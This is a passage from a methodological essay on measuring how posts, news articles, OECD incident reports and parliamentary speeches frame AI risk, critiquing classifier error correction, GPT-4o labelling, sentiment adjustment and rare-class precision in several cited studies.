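Unless sampling noise explains the discrepancy, the classifier cannot have been 71 per cent accurate in both categories and both years, because the reported shares would then imply a negative true share. But the true share before ChatGPT could still be anything from almost zero to a quarter.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected share that allows for uncertainty about the error rates. In one of their examples, a program mislabels 30 per cent of one category and 10 per cent of the other. Even with unlimited machine-labelled texts, a researcher would need about 200 texts labelled by people to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, and 10 points is nearly the size of the whole shift reported on LessWrong.

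### When the errors change

The correction assumes that the classifier made errors at the same rates in both years. Suppose instead that the true share of tangible posts stayed at 19 per cent and the classifier still recognised 85 per cent of them, but the share of abstract posts it mislabelled as tangible rose from 15 per cent to about 29 per cent. It would then report 0.19 × 0.85 + 0.81 × 0.29, or just under 40 per cent, as tangible, so the change in its errors would account for the entire shift without any change in framing.

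The 40 validation posts cannot rule this out. If they were spread over the two years in proportion to the corpus, only about 13 came from before ChatGPT, and perhaps ten of those were abstract. That is too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 15 per cent from one of 29 per cent.

Yeste and Rosso found that error rates differ between groups of texts. Their classifier wrongly detected one value, a concern for equality and justice, in 8.1 per cent of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, compared with 2.8 per cent in news. It also caught a larger share of the true cases in manifestos than in news. Across the 19 values, correcting both groups with the same error rates exaggerated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.9. The uncorrected counts were nearly right only because two kinds of error happened to cancel out. The larger shift of 16 points on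 LessWrong is therefore not necessarily a better estimate than the original 11.

Other researchers also assume that a classifier's errors stay constant when they measure trends. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) uses the same validation sample to correct the classifier's share for every month, and states that this treats the errors as constant. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), which estimates the share of toxic comments over time on three social media sites, states that estimates from more accurate classifiers are less sensitive to such assumptions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two groups are nearly equal, a modest bias left after correction can put the wrong one ahead.

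It is safer to have people label a separate sample from each period. In Yeste and Rosso's comparison of texts from nine languages, this method detected the clearest differences better than ordinary counts did with about 20 labelled documents per language. With about 58 per language, it detected 86 per cent of those differences, compared with 49 per cent for counts. Few researchers do this. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed studies that used trained classifiers and found only one that reported correcting for errors, although 90 per cent of the studies published simple statistics such as proportions.

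### Words that earlier posts could not contain

False positives may have risen on LessWrong after ChatGPT's release because one of the tangible examples names the product. A post that mentioned ChatGPT while arguing that a future AI would escape human control might score higher for the tangible category because of that word alone. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found that sentences that share more words tend to have more similar embeddings, and that this overlap seemed to dominate in every type of model it tested. One example sentence can matter a great deal because the single best match makes up 70 per cent of a post's score.

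One of the Swedish opinion pieces shows how this could happen. It accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and argued that techniques such as ChatGPT were only a small step from artificial general intelligence and therefore posed a major existential risk. Bruinsma and colleagues classed it as long-term, but a similarity classifier might have relied on the word "ChatGPT" instead.

The embedding program, Sentence Transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, is older than ChatGPT, according to the file history on its page. Its training therefore did not cover what the name refers to, and it represents the name using fragments such as "chat". The bias remains because the same fragments appear in the example sentence and in any post that uses the name.

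The size of the bias is unknown. Only one of the 32 tangible examples is known to name ChatGPT, and posts that mention a real product may well be more likely to discuss its misuse. The researchers published their example sentences, so anyone could easily replace every product name with "the AI system", in both the examples and the posts, and run the classifier again to see how much of the shift depends on the names. The abstract examples need checking too. Abstract scores could fall because members grew tired of discussing paperclips, even if they still feared losing control of AI as much as before.

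Vocabulary causes similar trouble in studies of longer periods. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) tracked the words that appeared and disappeared each year in several collections of text, and concluded that this turnover could make classifiers less accurate over time. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* tracks words linked to reasoning and intuition through old books, using a recent list of the 5,000 most common words. Its authors acknowledge that an idea people once expressed in other words could therefore wrongly seem to have become more popular.

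A change in who is writing can look like a change in what people think. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* found that capitalized "Figure" overtook "figure" in English books during the 1960s, probably because the collection included more scientific works, which use "Figure" to label charts. On LessWrong, ChatGPT may have attracted new members who were interested in present systems from the start. The researchers conclude that the community shifted its attention, but newcomers could have produced the same trend even if established members kept writing about the same risks. Comparing posts by people who wrote in both years would help separate these explanations.

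## Language models sort news reports into categories of AI risk

The LessWrong researchers expected newer language models to do better than their similarity classifier. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) tried both approaches on news articles. They first used the same embedding program, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to group 47,731 one-sentence descriptions of harm from AI. They then read two descriptions from each of the 212 largest groups and found that those in the same group tended to involve the same use of AI but different kinds of harm. A group about chatbots, for example, might include both leaked data and bad medical advice. They therefore switched to labelling with an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

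### From an article to a label

To label a text with an LLM, a researcher sends it to the model with written instructions, called a prompt. The text might be an article reporting that a hospital's AI system missed tumours in older patients, that nurses fear for their jobs, and that a professor calls talk of human extinction a distraction. Allaham and colleagues used "zero-shot" prompts, which contain definitions but no labelled examples.

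In the first prompt, the researchers define an impact as an effect of an AI system, good or bad, on people, organisations or society, and ask the model whether the article describes one. In the second, they ask it to write a one-sentence summary of each negative impact in the article. They preferred summaries to quotations because a quoted sentence can lack context. For the hospital article, the model might write one sentence about missed tumours and another about nursing jobs. In the third prompt, the researchers list the categories and ask the model to give each summary exactly one label.

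The one-label rule forces some arbitrary choices. The missed tumours could count as a technical failure, as unequal treatment of older people, or as the result of doctors relying too much on software. The third prompt also leaves out the article, so if the model had summarised the professor's remark as "AI could cause human extinction", it would probably label the summary as existential risk, although the professor was dismissing the idea. Like the similarity classifier, this method records which risks an article mentions, whatever the writer thinks of them.

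Finally, people label a sample by hand and compare their labels with the model's. Allaham and colleagues checked the category labels against summaries rather than whole articles, so this check could not reveal harms that the model had left out of the summaries.

### Existential risk in 27 countries

The researchers used GDELT, a free database of world news, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They could download only 42,853 of the 163,314 articles, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. GPT-4o labeled 32,439 articles as describing an impact and 16,312 as describing a negative impact.

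Of those 16,312 articles, 50.6 per cent mentioned "societal" risks and 32.9 per cent mentioned legal and rights-related ones, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI, appeared in 14.2 per cent, harmful content in 8.3 per cent, existential risk in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent.

These percentages leave out every article in which the model found no harm. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 per cent of all those downloaded. About half of the articles that mentioned an impact mentioned no negative one. The researchers did not analyse the positive impacts, so the study can't show whether the coverage was optimistic or pessimistic on balance.

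Societal risk is the most common category partly because it is broad, covering economic harm, deception, political misuse, authoritarian surveillance, defamation and damage to journalism. But economic risks alone appeared in 25.3 per cent of the articles, three and a half times as many as existential risk.

Existential risk has its own percentage only because the researchers added the category. Their starting scheme, which other researchers had drawn from eight government and 16 company policies, did not include it. While labelling 1,060 summaries by hand, two of the researchers added 16 categories for harms that did not fit the scheme. They then grouped all the categories into 12 broader ones.

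They published results for only six of the 12 categories, because GPT-4o was poor at recognising the others. One of the omitted categories, "system and operational risks", was the third largest by GPT-4o's count, with 14.2 per cent of all summaries. Existential risk, with 3.5 per cent, ranks fifth in the published list but ninth among all 12.

Existential risk was most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent in North America. However, Britain and Ireland supplied 87 per cent of the European articles that the researchers downloaded, and Israel supplied 92 per cent of the Middle Eastern ones, so the regional names are broader than the sample. Across all regions, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent from left-leaning ones. Allaham and colleagues highlight right-leaning outlets in Oceania,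 where 23.1 per cent of articles mentioned existential risk and 61.5 per cent mentioned societal risks. Both percentages are consistent with a sample of just 13 articles, three of which would have mentioned existential risk.

### What an average F1 hides

GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.60 when compared with the 1,060 human labels. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The average can be high even if one category scores poorly. For example, six categories with an F1 of 0.95 and one with 0.60 would average 0.90.

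The scores for individual categories are more informative. The last column below is the number of summaries the model put in a category divided by the number people put there, calculated as recall divided by precision.

| Category | Human labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Model's count relative to human count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 299 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| Legal and rights-related | 170 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.15 |
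| Cognitive | 57 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Content safety | 37 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.21 |
| Existential | 38 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| Environmental | 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| System and operational | 129 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| No impact | 97 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

GPT-4o was much better at recognising existential risk than its average suggests. It found 36 of the 38 cases, but also wrongly put about 12 other summaries in that category. The perfect recall for environmental risk is based on only 18 cases, so the true recall could be as low as about 0.81.

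GPT-4o did worst on summaries that describe no harm. The researchers found 97 of these, about 9 per cent of the sample, but GPT-4o recognised only about five. In the full collection, it put more than 99 per cent of summaries into one of the 12 risk categories, which probably explains much of the overcounting in the table. The study therefore exaggerates how much harm the news reported, but most of the large categories are inflated by similar amounts, so their order is probably right.

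The prompt printed in the paper also mistakenly repeats the definition of ethical risks, which concerns unequal access to AI, as the definition of existential threats. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, GPT-4o must have relied on the category's name to find 36 of the 38 cases. The mistake did little damage because the name is clear, but a model that can do this might also disregard correct definitions.

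GPT-4o chose a different category from the researchers for 36 per cent of the summaries. On review, the researchers judged that 14.6 per cent of all summaries had a plainly wrong label and that most of the other disagreements were defensible. Such reviews tend to be lenient because it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to come up with it independently. The two human coders had agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97 across 31 categories. They had developed many of the categories as they went along, so they may have shared an understanding that was missing from their written definitions.

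### The same news in seven domains

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used much the same procedure on news from six countries over the same period, but took their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk and sorts risks into seven domains. GPT-4o produced 36,793 summaries of harm from 12,385 articles. The researchers compared 50 articles with their summaries and found the summaries accurate for 48. Sorting into domains had a macro F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled summaries. Scores ranged from 0.76 for human-computer interaction to 1.00 for AI safety, failures and limitations.

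The rise from 0.60 to 0.90 does not mean that the model became better at identifying existential risk, because the safety domain covers more than that. It includes AI that pursues its own goals against human interests, unreliable software, systems that nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. A model that could not distinguish a warning about extinction from a report of a faulty chatbot could still score 1.00. If existential risk was as common in the 300 summaries as in the first study's hand-labelled sample, only about 11 of them concerned it.

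Warnings about extinction could also fall under other domains. The repository lists weapons that cause mass harm under malicious use, and weak regulation and competition between AI developers under socioeconomic and environmental harms. A summary such as "An unregulated race between AI companies could lead to human extinction" could reasonably go in either the socioeconomic domain or the safety domain.

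In the first study, 7.2 per cent of articles with a reported harm mentioned existential risk. In the second, 19.1 per cent mentioned something in the safety domain. Using that domain as a measure of existential risk would make such coverage seem more than twice as common, although both studies used the same database and covered the same period.

It is also unclear exactly how the model assigned the domains. Allaham and colleagues write that the prompt used the repository's subcategories, but the prompt in their appendix contains the first study's 32 labels, including the mistaken definition. Either they printed the wrong prompt or they converted the old labels into the seven domains without explaining how.

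The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each domain. The columns add up to more than 100% because an article can mention several domains.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
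| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic risks may reflect the importance of social justice there. But the country's sample has only 206 articles, and 72 per cent of them come from the *Daily Maverick*, so the figure could equally reflect the interests of that publication's editors. The Israeli sample is similarly concentrated, with 71 per cent of its articles coming from *The Jerusalem Post*.

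### Left, right and the business press

The researchers grouped American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. For discrimination and toxicity, the figures were 36.1 and 24.9 per cent. Misinformation appeared about equally often, at 20.8 and 21.6 per cent.

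Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 25.7 per cent of the right-leaning articles and 36.7 per cent of the left-leaning ones. They appeared most often in the "right-center" group, at 40.2 per cent. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business published more than 90 per cent of that group's articles, so the result may reflect the interests of business journalists more than a political position.

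The choice of categories can reverse a finding about politics. In the first study, right-leaning outlets in North America ranked first on societal risks, which appeared in 58.8 per cent of their articles. In the second, right-leaning American outlets ranked last on socioeconomic risks. The first study's societal category includes deception and political manipulation, but the MIT repository puts most of these under malicious use. Right-leaning outlets again ranked first in that category.

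Reports in the same category can also make opposite complaints. In the discrimination category, right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour. These are different frames in Entman's sense, with different victims and probably different remedies. In the safety domain, the researchers noticed that left-leaning outlets tended to discuss unreliable systems, while right-leaning outlets tended to discuss catastrophe and extinction. The domain's overall percentage does not show this difference.

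### More incidents, a smaller share

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses LLM labelling every day to track reports of harm from AI. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first groups articles about the same happening into "events". GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, screens out irrelevant events, and GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. An incident is an event in which AI leads to harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could. The models then label the individual articles in the same way, and if these labels differ from the event's label, the event takes the most common label among its articles.

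*AIM*, the public page of the OECD's monitor, listed about 18,580 incidents and hazards in late October 2026 and about 19,660 by 5 December, an increase of roughly 25 a day. The OECD says on the page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. In the abstract of a January talk, OECD (2026) instead described the share as stable while the number rose. A newspaper could truthfully report either that AI incidents are rising quickly or that they make up no more of AI news than before, because AI news as a whole has grown at least as fast.

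The count is more useful to a regulator who has to investigate the incidents, but it also rises when journalists pay more attention to AI. Atherton, who works on the separate AI Incident Database, told TIME that this partly explains the increase in that database. The share adjusts for the growth of AI news, but it can fall because companies launch more products or because a harm has become routine. A newspaper that covered the first voice-cloning scam may ignore later ones. Neither figure measures how dangerous AI is to use. That would require dividing the harms by the amount of use, as aviation researchers divide crashes by flights.

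The OECD also calculates its share from events rather than articles. If incidents begin to get more articles each than product launches do, a larger share of the articles readers see could be about harm even while the OECD's figure falls.

The OECD's own report, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that some themes make up a growing share of coverage, while the shares of others are declining or fluctuating. If each entry belongs to exactly one theme, the shares add up to 100 per cent, so when one theme's share grows, the combined share of the others falls, even if journalists report as many cases of them as before.

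Many of the hazards are warnings or forecasts, so a rise in hazards could mean that AI is causing more dangerous situations or that more people are issuing warnings. In December 2026 the monitor listed a warning from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction within years. The monitor has no separate harm type for extinction. It listed the harm as "Physical (death)", a label it also gave to Tesla's plans for self-driving cars.

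The monitor is also sometimes inconsistent in how it separates incidents from hazards. When AI systems discovered serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, the monitor listed the story twice in two days. It classed one entry as an incident because websites had gone offline for repairs, and the other as a hazard because no harm had occurred. It counted an attempted romance scam in Taiwan as an incident even though bank staff and police stopped it before the victim lost any money. In December, the monitor listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice in one day. Such duplicates inflate the count, and they also inflate the share unless duplicates are as common in ordinary AI news.

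Changes to the method make long-term trends harder to interpret. Before November 2024 the OECD used older machine-learning techniques, and it has been relabelling earlier entries with the new method. The categories also seem to have changed since then. The methodology page describes three, but the model's explanations for entries in late 2026 also mention "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". If stories that once counted as hazards now go into one of these categories, the share of incidents and hazards would fall even if the news stayed the same.

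## Comparing AI news with other news in four regions

The OECD divides the number of reports of harm from AI by the total volume of AI news. This ratio can't show whether AI gets worse press than other subjects, because newspapers report failures, lawsuits and scandals in every field. To find out, a researcher needs a comparison corpus of articles on other subjects from the same outlets and years, scored in the same way.

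Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020) found in *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* that 91 per cent of COVID-19 stories from major American outlets were negative in tone, compared with 54 per cent from major outlets elsewhere. If American journalists are more negative than others about most topics, their negative articles about AI are weak evidence that AI in particular alarms them.

Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, scored the sentiment of 23 million headlines on all subjects from 47 outlets popular in the United States and found that they grew more negative between 2000 and 2019. Nguyen and Hekman's finding that AI coverage grew more negative during the 2010s may partly reflect this wider trend.

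Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared AI news with other news in 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They searched for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" between January 2022 and September 2024 and found 48,201 articles, some of which mentioned AI only in passing or were about Air India. GPT-4o listed each article's three central topics, and the researchers kept the 8,924 articles whose topics included AI. They then randomly selected 1,000 of the excluded articles from each region for comparison.

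### The moral of a news story

Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Story Morals*, define a story moral as a general lesson about the world that the narrator wants to convey. An article about a hospital whose AI system missed tumours might have the moral "New technology needs careful testing before lives depend on it." A moral resembles the moral judgement that is part of Entman's definition of a frame, but it need not identify a problem or its cause.

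Piper and Pearman had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a one-sentence moral for every article. The models then condensed each moral into one to three keywords, such as "caution" and "safety". In response to a separate prompt, the models labelled sentiment as positive, negative or neutral.

The researchers wrote eight versions of each prompt by combining two wordings of the question, placing the article before or after the question, and including or omitting a line telling the model it was an expert interpreter of stories. They picked one version at random for each article and gave it to both models. Because a model's answers can change with the wording, a single prompt might have distorted all the results in the same way. Random assignment spreads the effects of each version roughly evenly across the regions, but it doesn't remove tendencies that a model shows under all eight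 versions.

To simplify the results, Piper and Pearman made two lists of keywords. The caution list has 13, including "risk", "safety", "privacy", "security" and "trust", and the innovation list has ten, including "progress", "growth", "efficiency" and "resilience". A story can match one list, both or neither.

Some of these words are ambiguous. "Security" might come from a story about AI that catches fraudsters, and "resilience" from one about workers who lost their jobs to AI. The caution list also includes "risk" but omits "skepticism", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". All five were among the keywords most distinctive of North American coverage, so the study may understate how cautionary that coverage was.

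It is also hard to say when a moral is correct. Hobson and colleagues showed online workers three morals, one written by GPT-4 and two by students, for each of 144 texts, which included folktales, film summaries and political news. For 68 per cent of the texts, a majority of the workers chose GPT-4's moral as the most applicable, but agreement between workers was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.01. A model's moral can therefore be acceptable even if another reader would draw a different one.

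Piper and Pearman had people rate the keywords that GPT-4o and Gemini gave for 100 AI articles. The raters found GPT-4o's keywords at least moderately relevant for 96 per cent of the articles and Gemini's for 82 per cent. But a rater who accepted "safety" as relevant might have accepted "progress" for the same article, which matters more for counting morals than for interpreting a single story. The paper reports no human check of the sentiment labels.

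### Negative about AI and about other subjects

The table shows the percentage of articles with negative sentiment, as estimated by Piper and Pearman's statistical model. The paper gives the North American figures and the range for the other regions, and the remaining figures are derived from its published coefficients.

| Region | AI articles | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1 | 40.8 |
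| China | 12.8 | 24.5 |
| Middle East | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| India | 14.3 | 14.9 |

North American AI articles were negative more than twice as often as those from any other region. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often. The gap between North America and the average of the other three regions was about 19 percentage points for AI articles and 20 for articles on other subjects. If North American journalists were unusually alarmed about AI in particular, the gap should be clearly larger for AI articles.

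They did not cover AI especially favourably either. Their AI articles were less often negative than their other articles, mainly because more of them were neutral. Among articles that were either positive or negative, about 57 per cent of those on AI and 59 per cent of those on other subjects were negative, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Chinese figures are more unusual, because the two Chinese outlets, the *South China Morning Post* and the state-run *China Daily*, were negative about half as often in AI articles as in the comparison articles. North American coverage of AI therefore looks gloomy beside theirs partly because the Chinese coverage was so favourable. Without the comparison articles, a researcher would probably have looked for the explanation only in North America.

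Twelve outlets can't represent four regions, however. The "Middle East" sample consists of Al Jazeera, which is based in Qatar, and two newspapers from the United Arab Emirates. *The Wall Street Journal* supplied 39 per cent of the North American AI articles, and Vicsek and colleagues found it more favourable to AI than *The New York Times* or *The Washington Post*. Outlets' choice of subjects also affects the average. Piper and Pearman found that North American AI coverage was more negative when it concerned politics, law, media or entertainment than when it concerned healthcare, computer chips or finance.

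### Sentiment about what?

A more basic problem is that both wordings of the sentiment question printed in the paper are about how the story presents AI, and the researchers apparently used them for the comparison articles too. If a comparison article describes a bitter budget dispute and mentions in one sentence that a ministry is testing AI, a model that follows the instructions will judge only that sentence.

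If the models did this consistently, the 40.8 per cent measures how North American newspapers portray AI when they mention it in passing, not their tone on other subjects. The models may instead have rated the tone of the whole article when it contained little about AI, in which case the two columns of the table measure different things. A model might also have taken "AI" to mean the airline in a report of an Air India emergency landing.

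Rejected articles are a useful comparison because they matched the same search, which makes them more likely to resemble the AI articles in length, section and industry. But they are not a sample of ordinary news, and the topic filter, with an F1 of 0.85 on 100 hand-labelled articles, will have left some AI stories among them. A random sample of each outlet's news, with a question about the tone of the whole article, would give a more reliable baseline. The finding about COVID-19 coverage makes it plausible that North American news is gloomy in general, but it concerns a single subject.

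### What happens when sentiment is held constant

Piper and Pearman also asked whether North American AI articles had more cautionary morals than their sentiment would predict. At least one caution keyword appeared in about 58 per cent of the models' readings of these articles, 15.1 percentage points more than in the other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points when the researchers added sentiment to the regression, which in effect compares articles within the same sentiment category (negative, neutral or positive). It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn.

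The coefficients show where the remaining gap comes from. They imply these percentages of readings with a caution keyword:

| Region | All AI articles | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 58 | 73 | 60 | 35 |
| Middle East | 47 | 72 | 59 | 35 |
| India | 42 | 68 | 54 | 30 |
| China | 39 | 64 | 50 | 26 |

An article from the Middle East was almost exactly as likely to have a cautionary moral as a North American one with the same sentiment. The 11-point difference between the two regions arises because Middle Eastern outlets published far more positive articles. Articles from Chinese outlets were less likely to have a cautionary moral even when the sentiment was the same.

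Piper and Pearman conclude that broader negativity in North American news, rather than heightened concern about AI, largely explains the region's cautionary morals. The fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points when sentiment is held constant does not establish this, because the sentiment label records how an article portrays AI. An editor who is worried about AI will publish more articles with a negative label, so holding the label constant removes the effect of that worry as well as the effect of any general negativity.

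Two hypothetical newspapers cover everything except AI in the same tone. The first is alarmed about AI and portrays it negatively in 60 per cent of its AI articles, while the second does so in 20 per cent. At both newspapers, 70 per cent of negative AI articles and 30 per cent of other AI articles have a cautionary moral. Overall, 54 per cent of the first newspaper's AI articles have a cautionary moral, compared with 38 per cent of the second's. Holding sentiment constant reduces this 16-point gap to zero, even though it comes entirely from the first newspaper's alarm about AI.

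Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. It can happen when a researcher wants to measure the total effect of a cause but holds constant a mediator, a variable through which the cause works. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect of education on breast cancer, with smoking as the mediator. Education raised the risk by 2 percentage points in total, but seemed to raise it by 13 when the researchers held smoking constant, because the second estimate left out the benefit that educated women gained from smoking less. When the effect through the mediator is in the same direction as the cause's other effects, as it seems to be in AI news, overadjustment makes the total effect look too small.

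The 15.1 figure is how much more often North American AI news taught a cautionary lesson, and the 5.0 figure is the same comparison among articles that were equally favourable to AI. Neither figure shows why North American outlets published so many unfavourable articles.

A more direct test would compare cautionary morals in AI news and other news. The two models also wrote morals for the 4,000 comparison articles, but the regression on cautionary morals covers only the AI articles. If North America's lead of about 15 points also appeared in the comparison articles, its news would be more cautionary in general, whereas a lead close to zero would mean the caution is mostly about AI. Piper and Pearman have published their data set, so other researchers could run this test.

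### Two models, perhaps one and a half opinions

The same model wrote each article's moral and supplied the sentiment label used to explain it. If GPT-4o misclassifies an ironic article as hostile to AI, it will probably also write a cautionary moral. Such shared errors strengthen the link between sentiment and caution, so the adjustment removes too much of the gap, and the true gap may be larger than 5.0 points. Random errors in the sentiment labels would make the adjustment remove too little, because random error in a predictor makes real relationships harder to detect (*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, 2026). The paper does not show which kind of error is larger.

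One remedy would be to take the sentiment from one model and the moral from the other, but this helps only if the two models make errors on different articles. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. With three wrong answers available, the models gave the same one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors.

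Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information a panel of models provides:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two models with that correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4. In Kohli's main task, the models judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it, so the figure for news articles could be different.

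Models can share mistakes and still disagree substantially. Piper and Pearman ranked each model's moral keywords by frequency and compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap. This measure runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists, and gives most weight to the top places. The overlap was 0.32 for the top ten keywords and 0.40 for the top hundred. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, since one model may use "prudence" where the other uses "caution", and both words are on the caution list.

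But the models also differed in how often they assigned a caution keyword. The regression implies that Gemini did so for AI articles about 17 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, a wider gap than the one between North America and the other regions. This need not distort the regional comparison, because both models read every article, and Piper and Pearman found that the adjusted gap remained positive for each model separately. A figure such as 58 per cent, however, depends heavily on which models produced it.

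Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found a similar contrast when GPT-4o and a later Gemini model checked human-written morals for ten basic values, such as security and achievement. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 35.9 per cent of the morals, compared with 4.8 per cent for Gemini.

Wu and Piper also asked people and models for the morals of 14 novels, using plot summaries in 14 languages. The morals that the leading models gave varied less across languages than the ones people gave, even though Wu and Piper prompted the models to answer as native speakers from particular countries. A reader in Mumbai might therefore take a different lesson from an article in *The Times of India* than GPT-4o does.

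### Other comparisons between countries

Piper and Pearman know of only one earlier large study that compared AI news across cultures, by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), which covered 12 countries. They report that it also found North American news more negative than news from other regions. They group it with studies that used topic models or word lists, methods they criticise as unreliable for interpretation and unable to capture a story's narrative structure. Even so, the agreement makes it less likely that the difference in tone is an artefact of using GPT-4o and Gemini. Explaining the difference still requires knowing how the same outlets cover other subjects.

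Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026) describes a study by Bárbara Mota of 6,829 articles from 12 major newspapers between 2010 and 2024, half from the global North and half from the global South. Using a topic model and sentiment analysis, Mota found fundamentally different accounts of AI in the two groups. Coverage in the South expressed more hope that AI would help countries develop faster and depend less on richer ones. If so, some of the difference in tone may reflect what people in each region expect from AI, as well as how their newspapers usually report the news.

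## Threat and opportunity in the speeches of 33 parliaments

Parliaments publish nearly everything their members say in debates, while newspapers choose which politicians to quote. To study how politicians talk about AI and work, researchers collected 1,514,950 speeches from the records of 33 national parliaments, including those of India, Japan, Kenya, Brazil, the United States and much of Europe. The collection covers January 2023 to April 2026 and excludes procedural remarks.

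The study covers AI's effects on jobs, wages, skills and working conditions, not AI risk in general. A speech warning that AI could help terrorists or escape human control counts only if the speaker also connects AI to work. The results therefore can't show how often parliaments discuss existential risk, or whether politicians are optimistic about AI as a whole.

### Finding one speech in 285

The researchers identified 5,317 speeches about AI and work, or 0.35 per cent of the total. When a subject is this rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more irrelevant speeches than relevant ones. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 speeches (0.5 per cent) are relevant, and that a classifier finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 450 relevant speeches and 995 irrelevant ones, so about 31 per cent of the speeches it flags are relevant.

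In general, if π is the share of texts that are relevant, s the share of relevant texts that the classifier finds, and q the share of irrelevant texts that it wrongly flags:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, shows how high the ratio s/q has to be when positive cases are rare. If 1 per cent of cases are positive, a tool has to flag positive cases at 99 times the rate of negative ones for half its flags to be correct. At 0.5 per cent the ratio has to be 199, and the classifier in the example has a ratio of only 90.

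Real classifiers have the same problem. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares two programs that label reports of political events. On the rarest types of event, the weaker program wrongly flagged just 0.3 per cent of the other texts, but only 37 per cent of its flags were correct, and it missed about three quarters of the true cases. The better program had an F1 score of 0.62 on rare types and 0.85 on common ones.

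LLM labelling does not remove the problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of its views that goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1 per cent and the model wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of acceptable content, the measured share is nearly double the true one. Missing a tenth of the true cases would lower it by only a tenth. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and they treat a sudden rise in the measured share as suspect until they have relabelled the same items.

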